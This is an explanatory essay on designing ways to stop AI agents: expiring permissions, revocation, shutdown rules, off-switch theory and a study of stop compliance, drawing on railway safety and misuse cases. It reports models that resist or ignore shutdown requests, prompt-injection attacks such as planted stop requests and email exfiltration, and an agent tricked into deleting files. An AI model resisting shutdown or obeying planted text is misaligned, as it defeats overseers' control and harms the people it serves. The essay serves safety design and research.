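A victim who can prove its identity still has to find out whose agent is causing the harm. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group developing a standard for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. The website would look up the operator's public key and use it to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests. If the standard also required each operator to publish an emergency contact next to its key, the victim could use the signature to find out whom to call.

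Signatures can't identify agents that don't use them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face presumably wouldn't have. Signatures would still help a website give signed agents normal access and unsigned ones very little, but that might also shut out ordinary people whose browsers look automated.

The other half of the work is *revocation*, which means cancelling an identity or permission already issued. An agent typically holds a separate digital pass, or token, for each service it uses. OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, includes a way to cancel them, but some services check tokens without asking the issuer and keep accepting a cancelled one until it expires. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, has developed a way for one service to notify others immediately that someone's access has ended, which would shorten the delay wherever companies adopt it.

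Agents make revocation harder because they can pass work to other agents. If the purchasing agent has asked a second agent to negotiate with a shipping firm, cancelling the first agent's tokens may leave the second negotiating. To stop both, the furniture maker needs a record of which permissions came from which, so that it can cancel a permission and everything derived from it. NIST sought comments in early 2026 on how existing identity standards should apply to AI agents. US railroads have had a federal rule on revoking compromised keys since 2010, but there is no comparable rule for AI agents.

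## Stopping when the command cannot get through

A stop command may never reach the system it is meant to stop. Cables break, radios fail, and the fault that makes a stop necessary may also cut off the system. Railway engineers dealt with this problem long ago by making each train depend on continuous permission to move. If a train loses that permission for any reason, it stops.

### The closed-circuit principle

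The simplest example is the track circuit, which detects trains. A battery feeds a weak current into the rails at one end of a stretch of track. At the other end, the current holds a relay (an electrically operated switch) in the position that lets the signal show clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current takes that shorter path. The relay loses power, and the signal changes to stop. A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect.

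The Code of Federal Regulations requires this *closed-circuit principle* for nearly all control circuits that affect the safety of trains. A related rule requires that a burned-out lamp not make a signal show a less restrictive indication than intended. Engineers call such designs *fail-safe*, meaning that a fault or a lost signal leads to the safe state, so faults cause false stops instead of missed ones.

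A few faults remain dangerous. Rust or sand on the rails can prevent a train's wheels from making good contact, so the relay stays up and the signal shows clear with a train on the track. A railroad that knows of such conditions must protect trains in some other way. Stray current can also hold up a relay that should have dropped, so in most other safety circuits railroads must keep leakage below 75 per cent of the current that would hold the equipment in its permissive state. Software has a similar problem when a program keeps accepting an old stored copy of a permission.

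The closed-circuit rule exempts the trackside part of an intermittent train stop. A locomotive detects this part only when passing it. If the part is missing, the locomotive detects nothing and keeps going, which is probably why the exemption exists.

Positive train control (PTC) applies the principle by radio. The dispatcher's permission, or *movement authority*, covers a stated stretch of track, and the onboard computer brakes the train before the end of that stretch unless an extension has arrived. A train that loses contact can use its remaining authority but can't get more. PTC also stops or slows a train when information is missing. The Federal Railroad Administration (2022) explains that PTC must stop a train before a work zone unless the dispatcher or a track worker has let it in. On lines with signals, PTC must also hold the train to restricted speed if it doesn't know the position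 of a main-line switch ahead.

### When PTC fails on the road

US rules let a train continue at a lower speed if its PTC fails after it has left its first terminal, although the principle, applied strictly, would stop it. The speed limits in eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* depend on what other protection the line has. In the table, block signals are ordinary trackside signals that each guard one stretch of line.

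| Protection still working | Passenger train | Freight train carrying material poisonous to inhale | Other freight train |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block signals | 40 mph | 30 mph | 40 mph |
| Block signals | 59 mph | 40 mph | 49 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 mph | 79 mph | 79 mph |

The crew must report the failure as soon as they safely can. If the fault is in the train's own equipment, the train may go no farther than the next place designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. On lines where dispatchers deliver orders only through PTC, the railroad must also clear other traffic from the stretch ahead. Until then, the train must keep to restricted speed, which means no more than 20 mph and slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see.

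A train without PTC still has a driver, a dispatcher and usually signals, so continuing at 49 mph is much less dangerous than it would be without them. Halting it on the main line would strand the people on board and block the trains behind. The lower speed also limits the damage if something else goes wrong, since a train at 40 mph has about a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 79 mph.

The rules are stricter before departure. If PTC fails to start up, the train generally may not leave, which makes sense because a train standing in a terminal is already safe. In 2014 the Federal Railroad Administration revised the rules for failures en route and added provisions for other failures, including one that let trains depart without working PTC but expired at the end of 2022.

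Since then, a failed server has been able to keep all of a railroad's trains at their terminals. In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, roughly three a day, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. The agency also knew of eight outages that year that each affected several trains. An outage lasting from midday into the evening would force commuters to find another way home.

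In October 2024 the agency proposed letting trains depart during these wider outages. For the first 24 hours they would follow the limits for failures en route, and after that they could not exceed restricted speed. The restricted-speed limit was meant to make railroads and their suppliers fix the fault quickly. A single train with faulty onboard equipment would still not be allowed to depart, and the agency could withdraw the concession from a railroad whose outages kept recurring. Unions worried that the flexibility might delay repairs. The freight railroads' trade associations, AAR and ASLRRA (2025), supported the concession but called restricted speed after 24 hours "unduly burdensome". Two commuter railroads had said that their recent outages lasted only about two hours, so the restricted-speed limit might rarely apply. The proposal was still not in the rules by July 2026, when eCFR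 listed the expired exceptions.

Until the rules change, railroads need permission each time they run trains without PTC. On 5 December 2025, two Florida railroads, Brightline and Florida East Coast, lost their PTC back-office servers. That same day, the Federal Railroad Administration let them run without PTC until just before midnight on 8 December, subject to speed limits and other restrictions, according to its *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025). The agency normally has 45 days to decide. Planned outages also need approval, as the agency's *Regulations Governing Certain Positive Train Control System Outages* explains. In February 2026, a Chicago-area commuter railroad had to request two, to maintain its network and replace firewall hardware, according to the agency's *Northeast Illinois Regional Corporation's Request To Amend Its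 Positive Train Control System*.

Running at restricted speed has its own risks. Five of the seven collisions in the Federal Railroad Administration's September 2026 advisory happened at 20 mph or less, which was within the numerical limit but too fast for what the crews could see. The agency suspects that some crews had come to rely on PTC to enforce the 20 mph cap and paid less attention to visibility. Staff at an AI company who take over during an outage could have the same trouble if they seldom practise.

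### Permissions that expire

An AI agent can work on the closed-circuit principle if the ordinary program that carries out its actions needs a short-lived permission, which a separate server keeps renewing. To stop the agent, someone tells the server to refuse the next renewal, and nothing has to reach the agent. Software engineers have used such permissions, called *leases*, since the 1980s.

Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the program asks for a new one every 20 seconds, trying again repeatedly if a request fails:

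1. At 12:00:00 the server issues a permission that is valid until 12:01:00.
2. At 12:00:20 the program renews it until 12:01:20.
3. At 12:00:25 a manager withdraws the permission. The agent's network connection then fails, so no stop command can reach it.
4. From 12:00:40 the program asks for renewals and gets no answer.
5. At 12:01:20 the permission runs out, and the program stops passing on the agent's actions.

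The withdrawal took effect after 55 seconds. The delay is always between 40 and 60 seconds, depending on how recently the program had renewed its permission. The same delay applies when the permission server fails and nobody wants a stop, so an outage of less than 40 seconds stops no agents, and one of more than 60 seconds stops them all.

Cloud companies already issue credentials that expire, but commonly only after about an hour. In that time, the 1,000 faulty agents in the earlier example, which together take 100 bad actions a second, could take 360,000, while the company could tolerate only 30,000.

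### Choosing the interval

A shorter permission limits the harm after permission is withdrawn but makes the agents more vulnerable to brief outages. The table uses the same 1,000 agents and invented figures for how often the permission server fails.

| Permission lasts | Most bad actions after withdrawal | Outages a year that stop every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 6,000 | 12 |
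| 5 minutes | 30,000 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | 1 |

In that example, detecting the fault and deciding to stop took four of the five minutes available, so the permission can last at most 60 seconds. The company could choose a shorter one, but the benefit would probably be small. It should still send an ordinary stop command, which normally works within a second or so. The expiry matters only when that command doesn't arrive. If that happens once every two years, cutting the permission to 10 seconds would prevent about 2,500 bad actions a year and cause 88 more stoppages, or 28 bad actions prevented per extra stoppage. Few companies would accept that unless each action could do serious harm.

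A more reliable permission server would help more. One that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. A spare server reduces this downtime, but it may keep renewing a permission if it has no record of the withdrawal. A company can avoid that by running three servers and requiring at least two to approve each renewal and at least two to record each withdrawal. Any two servers will then include at least one that has recorded the withdrawal and will block the renewal. If the servers failed independently, two would be down together for less than two minutes a year, but in practice a bad software update could disable all three.

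An agent's permission could also run out after a certain number of actions, much as a movement authority runs out after a certain distance. Suppose an agent normally acts six times a minute, and its permission covers 60 seconds or ten actions, whichever comes first. If a fault makes it act 100 times a second, it can take only ten actions before it needs a renewal, instead of the 6,000 that the time limit alone would allow. The server must also refuse to renew more often than usual, or the faulty agent will request another ten.

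The company also has to decide what the server should check before each renewal. The current in a track circuit runs through the rails that the train is about to use, so it is evidence about the track. If the server renews every permission automatically, a renewal shows only that the server is working. It would be better to renew only while the monitoring software is running, the agent's logs are arriving and the person on call has answered the last serious alert. A failure in the monitoring would then stop the agents instead of letting them run unobserved.

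### What an agent may do during an outage

When a permission expires, the system should enter its chosen safe state, such as manual dispatch for the ambulance service. The railway rules for failures suggest a middle course for agents doing useful work. During an outage, an agent could finish tasks it had begun, at a reduced rate, but start no new ones. It would stop completely after a fixed period. For example, the furniture maker's purchasing agent might confirm delivery dates for existing orders for a few hours, but place no new orders.

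Allowing reduced operation is riskier than letting a train continue, because the program can't distinguish an outage from a withdrawal of permission. Its renewal request goes unanswered in both cases. The company should therefore allow only actions that would be acceptable even after somebody had ordered a stop. Confirming a delivery date probably passes that test, but sending payments doesn't. If the server refuses the renewal, the permission has clearly been withdrawn, and the program can stop the agent at once.

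Reduced operation also needs some other protection, as a train without PTC relies on its driver and the signals. For an agent, this could be an employee who approves each action, or a bank that rejects payments above a set amount. If no such protection exists, the agent should stop.

### Copies, open weights and work already handed on

Expiring permissions can stop copies of a model that the company has forgotten. When nobody renews a permission, every copy that depends on it stops, whereas a stop command has to reach every copy, so somebody must know where they all are. With expiring permissions, the model version that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026 might have stopped without anyone having to find it.

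Running copies on several clouds complicates this. If all the clouds share one permission server, an outage there also stops copies on clouds that are working normally. If each cloud has its own server, the company has to withdraw permission on every one, and copies keep running wherever it fails to do so. A copy that an agent or a thief starts outside the company's systems needs no permission, so stopping it may take the broader, coordinated measures that Feldgoise and colleagues describe.

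A model is hardest to stop once its weights have been downloaded. A developer can build a permission check into the software published with the weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the check. A developer that only wants customers to run the model on their own machines can do better by encrypting the weights and having secure hardware fetch a fresh key at intervals, though this protection lasts only until someone extracts the unencrypted weights. Some researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, but existing chips without this feature would remain in use for years.

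Even after a model's weights are public, outsiders can control what a copy can reach. A cloud company can require agents on its servers to renew their permission, and a bank or online shop can refuse any agent without current permission. The copy could still write text, search for weaknesses in software and use services that don't check. A developer that publishes the weights therefore permanently gives up most of the power to stop the model.

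Work that an agent has handed to another system may also continue after the agent stops. A script the agent had scheduled to run every night would still run that night, unless the computer running it checked for a current permission each time. The agent may also have passed a task to a second agent with its own permission. If the second agent can get a full 60 seconds just before the first one's permission expires, it can run for up to 120 seconds after the withdrawal, and a chain of five agents could take five minutes to stop. The company can prevent these added delays by requiring that a permission passed to another agent expire no later than the original. The whole chain then stops within 60 seconds, even if the company has lost track of which agent delegated which task.

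### Keeping the stop out of the model's control

In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. A stop should therefore act through something the model doesn't control. If the permission check is an instruction in the agent's prompt, or a file the agent can edit, the stop depends on the agent's cooperation. The ordinary program that holds the passwords is a better place for the check, provided the agent can't change that program. The safest place is the service at the other end, such as the bank, which can use its own clock to reject an expired permission even if the clock on the agent's computer has been set back.

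The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) has a similar requirement for locomotives. If a railroad connects its main train control system to a locomotive's electronics, it must provide a manual fallback that can stop the locomotive safely if electronic control is lost. Railroads must also secure signal equipment housings against unauthorised entry. The permission server needs comparable protection from the agents it governs. The agents that got into OpenAI's research systems in July 2026 might have reached a permission server on the same network. The server should have separate accounts and administrators, and nobody should keep its passwords anywhere an agent can read them.

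## Training a model to accept a stop, and from whom

A company can cut off an agent without the model's cooperation, but it helps if the model also stops when told to, because it can then report what it finished and what it left half done. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules under which their models should accept an order to stop from the people they work for. Neither company gives outsiders the authority to issue one.

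### The published rules

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In the January 2026 version, Claude takes instructions from three kinds of *principal*: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic wants Claude to put safety first, which largely means not undermining its principals' ability to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may openly object to a shutdown, but it may not lie or sabotage anything to prevent one. Anthropic admits that Claude might not always behave as intended.

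OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October 2025 wording, goes into more detail about stopping:

- The model may not adopt evading shutdown as a goal.
- Every task it agrees with a user must have a "shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the model does nothing more until someone confirms a new task.
- If the model passes work to other agents, it must make sure that they also respect requests to stop.
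- Before an irreversible step, the model should prepare for an abrupt stop, for example by backing up data and writing down how to undo what it has done.

The last rule would help the agent that was moving customer records between two databases. The timer is like an expiring permission, except that the model has to enforce it on itself.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this text with a version organised around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the new version adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the new one probably keeps the older ranking of instructions in outline.

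| | Anthropic (January 2026) | OpenAI (October 2025 wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count | Anthropic, businesses building on Claude, users | OpenAI, businesses building on its models, users |
| Ranking among them | Usually in that order, but not strictly | Strictly in that order |
| Text from a website or tool | Information, not an order | No authority, unless someone with authority delegates it |
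| Messages from another agent | Information, unless that agent is acting as a principal | No authority if they arrive as a tool's output |

OpenAI slightly loosened the rule in the third row in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a model may now sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A website's notice that an agent is sending too many requests might qualify.

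### Honest pleas and planted instructions

Both companies rank outside text so low because of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions where a model will read them. If the model obeyed whatever it read, anyone who could put text in front of it could control it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The model should tell the user about the request and send nothing.

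A plea from someone the agent is harming usually arrives in the same way. Suppose the hinge supplier's clerk had answered one of the 840 orders with an email asking the purchasing agent to stop. The agent would treat the email as outside text with no authority, but the email is still information, and a sensible agent would conclude from it that the furniture maker doesn't want 840 deliveries of hinges. Stopping would serve both the outsider and the deployer here, because they want the same thing.

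Deciding whether to stop is harder when only an outsider is harmed. A price-comparison company's agent might check a small pharmacy's website so often that patients can't order their prescriptions. The company would lose nothing, but the pharmacist might write, "Please stop, people can't get their medicine." OpenAI warns its models not to let moral pressure from low-ranking text, such as "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die", change how they apply higher-ranking rules. Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency, but an honest message in an emergency will often contain one.

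Neither company wants its model to ignore the pharmacist. In its 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model to consider third parties' likely preferences when it interprets instructions, and to prefer methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 2026 version includes care for the people a task affects. But OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. The agent therefore has to weigh the pharmacist's plea within the limits of the job it was given. Training that rewards it for resisting planted text may well teach it to disregard honest pleas too.

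### Less proof for caution than for freedom

One possible answer is to require less proof for requests to be careful than for requests to do more. Anthropic already asks Claude to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests for caution, though it wrote this rule for requests from businesses and users. Extending the rule to outsiders would let the agent act on the pharmacist's message without knowing who sent it.

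Suppose that pausing avoids $5,000 of harm if the request is justified and wastes $100 if it isn't. If *q* is the probability that the request is justified, the agent should pause when

*q* × $5,000 > (1 − *q*) × $100

which holds whenever *q* is above about 2 per cent. A request to lift a spending limit has the opposite stakes. If it gains $100 when genuine and loses $5,000 when not, the agent should be about 98 per cent sure before agreeing.

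An attacker could easily exploit a 2 per cent standard. A rival of the furniture maker could hide the words "stop all purchasing" in pages that its agent is likely to read, and repeat this every day with almost no effort. If 60 fake requests arrived for every justified one, *q* would fall to 1.6 per cent, and the agent would be right to ignore them all, including the justified ones.

A request to stop can sound cautious and still be harmful. A burglar, for example, would benefit if a security agent paused. The stranger who changed his display name got an agent to delete its files as well as stop. The lower standard should therefore apply only to a pause that is harmless and easy to reverse, and never to deleting, disabling or handing over anything.

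The pause should also be narrow. An agent that receives the pharmacist's plea could leave the pharmacy's website alone, continue with its other work and ask the deployer what to do. As with a right to be left alone, a rival would gain little by sending such a message from its own website. The arrangement can still be abused, because the owner of a website doesn't write everything on it. A rival could post "stop ordering from us" in a supplier's customer reviews.

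### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a robot's uncertainty about what a human wants to explain why it would let the human stop it. In the paper's model, the robot tries to do what is best for the human. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone.

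If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. The value of deferring therefore depends heavily on who holds the button:

| Who holds the button | Value of deferring (acting is worth 2) |
|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 6 |
| Someone who is wrong one time in ten | 5 |
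| A stranger who guesses | 1 |
| A rival who always presses stop | 0 |
| A rival who stops only the good actions | −4 |

On these figures, a robot would let its owner stop it but not a stranger or a rival. But a single error rate treats false stops and missed stops alike. Suppose an affected neighbour stops every bad action and wrongly stops a share *f* of the good ones. Deferring is then worth 6 − 6*f*, which is more than acting is worth if the neighbour stops fewer than two thirds of the good actions. So a neighbour who often stops good actions can still be worth obeying if they reliably notice real harm.

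The game also has only one human, who both presses the button and receives the benefit. The pharmacist is a good judge of what her patients need, but the robot in the game gives that no weight. For the result to cover outsiders, the machine would also have to try to avoid harm to them.

Another difficulty is that the robot's willingness to defer depends on its being unsure. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, reworked the model so that it could handle any beliefs and any degree of human error. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and good and bad outcomes are still worth +10 and −10, deferring beats acting only while

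*e* < 1 − *p*

A robot that is 95 per cent sure will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. One that is completely sure has no reason to defer to anyone fallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error could make the robot overconfident. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but an error in the robot's software sets it at 0.99. The robot would calculate that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it would override a person who is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. With the correct probability, deferring is worth 5.5 and acting only 2. The error that makes the stop necessary also causes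 the robot to resist it. Carey argued for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified component works, even if their beliefs about what people want are badly wrong.

Current language models don't make decisions by this calculation, but Anthropic seems to have taken the objection seriously. It asks Claude to treat accepting shutdown as a priority regardless of how much Claude doubts its own judgement. This protects against a model that is confidently wrong, but it also means the model will stop when it is right. That tradeoff is probably good when the people responsible for the model order the shutdown, but it would be a poor one if a stranger could demand the same obedience.

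### Interruptions during training

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about what people want. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward. If people often turn a delivery robot back in one corridor, it receives less reward there and may learn to take another route, even though nobody meant to teach it that.

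Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods avoid this. They treated an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions. Whether the agent learns from the override depends on how it values the situation it has just entered. Two standard methods, with the usual discount for later rewards left out, are:

- **Q-learning:** reward now + value of the *best* action available next
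- **Sarsa:** reward now + value of the action *actually taken* next

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for completing a delivery through a corridor and 0 if people turn it back, which they do half the time. Q-learning values the corridor at 10 because continuing is the best action there, whether or not people allow it. Sarsa values it at 5 on average. If another route is worth 7, the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the corridor and the people in it, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor.

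*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes Q-learning as "safely interruptible" for this reason. Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely the program is to choose each action, are not, though a simple change sometimes fixes them. In the definition used in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a safely interruptible agent can still learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. That requires enough exploration, so people can't interrupt it all the time while it is learning. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the method fails if the share of interruptions that take effect rises towards 100 per cent too quickly. It proposes letting an interrupted agent continue in a simulation, where it still seems to be earning rewards. This depends on fooling the agent, which seems a poor long-term plan for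 increasingly capable systems.

Orseau and Armstrong's result doesn't depend on who interrupts the agent. An agent that is indifferent to interruption won't learn to avoid it, whether it comes from the owner or a rival, so someone else has to decide whose commands reach the agent. The result doesn't automatically carry over to today's language models, because developers mostly train them with policy-gradient methods. If a model loses its reward whenever a training task ends early, it could learn to prioritize finishing over stopping.

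### How often models stop when told

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how seven models respond to stop requests in the middle of a task. They inserted a request into recordings of agents at work and asked each model to continue from there. They used 50 recordings each from two standard tests, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real programmers' sessions with coding agents. They tested six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models.

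The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or first check whether its trusted operator had digitally signed the request. The researchers counted delaying, refusing or continuing the task as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. At 1.4 per cent, a stop request sent to the 1,000 faulty agents in the earlier example would leave about 14 of them running, so the company would still need a way to stop them from outside the model.

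In a smaller set of trials, Biyani and colleagues also hid a stop request in files and database results that the agent read during its task. The agent had no way to check who had sent the request, and the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
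| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models least likely to stop for a planted request were mostly the ones that ignored genuine requests most often. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents "trade one failure for the other". Their results measure the same conflict found in the published rules. Signatures helped a great deal, and Fable 5's failures fell from 23 per cent to none. But a pharmacist has no key to sign with, so her message would be unsigned.

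The trade-off may be less severe than it appears in the table. The planted requests all used the same wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer. When that wording arrived openly but unsigned, the seven models together failed to stop in only about 3 per cent of trials (roughly 11 of 350). Qwen and Fable 5 must therefore have obeyed the open request most of the time, yet together they stopped for only one of the 64 planted copies. They can evidently take some account of where a request appears, though the exact rates are uncertain because each model received only 32 planted requests.

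The wording of the request also mattered. Without signatures, a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop produced the most failures, 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3 took one such warning as a reason to hurry and finish. In the signed trials on Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious, although few of them had used the signature check. On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. These failures were less than 1 per cent of all SWE-chat trials, and in some SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the "delay" option.

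Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, had no failures on SWE-chat. The request came as the user's next message on SWE-chat, but on Terminal-Bench it was attached to a tool's output, which the developers of those two models teach their models to distrust. This may explain part of the difference in results, though the trials also differed in other ways. The models may also have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models judged the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench recordings very easy to identify as tests, but rated the SWE-chat recordings about as test-like as real use.

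Biyani and colleagues tested only programming work, and none of their requests came from an outsider reporting harm. A researcher could easily extend their method by planting a truthful complaint like the pharmacist's in some recordings and a rival's false one in others, then counting how often each model pauses for the truthful complaint and continues after the false one.

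## Preventing misuse of the power to stop

A signature proves who sent a stop command, and training can teach a model to ignore planted ones. Neither prevents misuse by someone who has a valid password, built the machine or runs the government. The best-documented case of a manufacturer accused of such misuse comes from Polish railways.

### Trains that locked up in rival workshops

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls passenger trains to a regional railway, Koleje Dolnośląskie. Four years later the railway invited bids to overhaul them and chose an independent workshop, SPS, on price. After the overhaul the trains would not start, so SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector to find out why.

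iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes what they found. The control software originally seems to have disabled any train that stood unused for ten days. Newag blamed SPS's servicing, but then two trains that had never been to the workshop locked up in the same way. Newag got those two running again without explaining how. When the researchers examined them afterwards, the limit had risen to 21 days, and the software also checked whether the train was near a known workshop. In one batch of trains this check misfired. They shut down while passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, a town with a rival repair works, and left their passengers stranded.

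Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes a train that locked itself by date, from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. The researchers examined 29 trains from several railways and found locks in 24. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* reports that they told a conference they were "100% certain" of their findings. Poland's computer emergency response team judged the analysis trustworthy.

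In its position paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag denies ever installing anything to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation. It also says that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, and that the researchers broke the law and endangered passengers.

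The argument about motive is weak, because five per cent of Newag's 2020 revenue would be about 66 million złoty, and one of the researchers told iFixit that the company had charged around €25,000 to unlock a train. Newag had also suggested that competitors or the researchers might have tampered with the software. But as Woźniak points out, Newag says in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. They had changed only stored settings, because altering the program would have meant recertifying it. So the evidence favours the researchers, though it doesn't prove who at Newag, if anyone, ordered the locks.

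Newag is suing SPS and the three researchers in two courts. In Warsaw, where the trial began in August 2024, it wants about 6.5 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition. In Gdańsk, it wants 5.1 million złoty for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. Both cases were under way in July 2025. In June 2025, three more trains locked up, and Newag at first refused to unlock them. Prosecutors in Kraków have also taken over a criminal investigation. Newag says the competition authority declined in 2022 to open a case against it, but Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare* reported a later investigation by the authority.

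The copyright case depends partly on a 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court. The ruling allows the lawful buyer of a program to correct errors in it by decompiling it, which means turning it back into a form people can read. The correction may include disabling a function. Newag argues that changing a setting did not correct an error, so the researchers did not need to decompile anything. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which setting to change without reading the program.

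The locks went undetected because they looked like faults. A company that hosts an AI model could do something similar with less effort. It could slow its service to a customer who also uses a rival's model and blame a technical problem, and the customer would have no program to decompile.

### A former employee and more than 100 cars

In early 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop sounding. The dealer that sold the cars had fitted each with a box so that the dealer could immobilise the car if the buyer fell behind on payments. Employees sent the commands through a website.

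Police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealer had recently laid off. Wired reported at the time that the dealer had closed his account but he allegedly got in with a colleague's. He first looked up customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 and began working through it alphabetically. The dealer at first thought the complaints were due to mechanical failures. After about five days it reset every employee's password, which ended the attack, and police traced the suspect through the website operator's access logs.

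The box could prevent a car from starting but couldn't stop a moving one. Without that limit, the same commands could have cut engines on a motorway.

### Cones on driverless taxis

Members of the public can misuse a stop function without needing a password. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi made it stop, switch on its hazard lights and wait until someone removed the cone. They published instructions before a state vote on whether to let the companies Cruise and Waymo expand. Waymo called the tactic vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. The state approved the expansion in August.

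In September 2024 a woman riding alone in a Waymo taxi in the same city reported that two men had stood in front of it and demanded her phone number. The car waited, as it should when people are in its way, which makes this kind of misuse hard to prevent in software. A remote operator who can talk to the passenger and call the police would help more.

Railways have had the same trouble with emergency brakes. In February 2026 a 25-year-old man pulled the brakes on a train carrying oil through Poland to Ukraine. He will not stand trial because psychiatrists found he was insane at the time, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026). Poland's internal security agency is still investigating whether someone else gave him the idea.

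### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the label had been used for foreign adversaries and never for an American company. MeriTalk explains that the designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, which affects those contractors much as a stop command would.

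The government argued that a supplier able to influence its model is a security risk to a military that depends on the model. Anthropic argued that the government was misusing a security power to punish the company for disagreeing.

The government made the designation twice, under different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second while the case continued. The three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war. They agreed that the case needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

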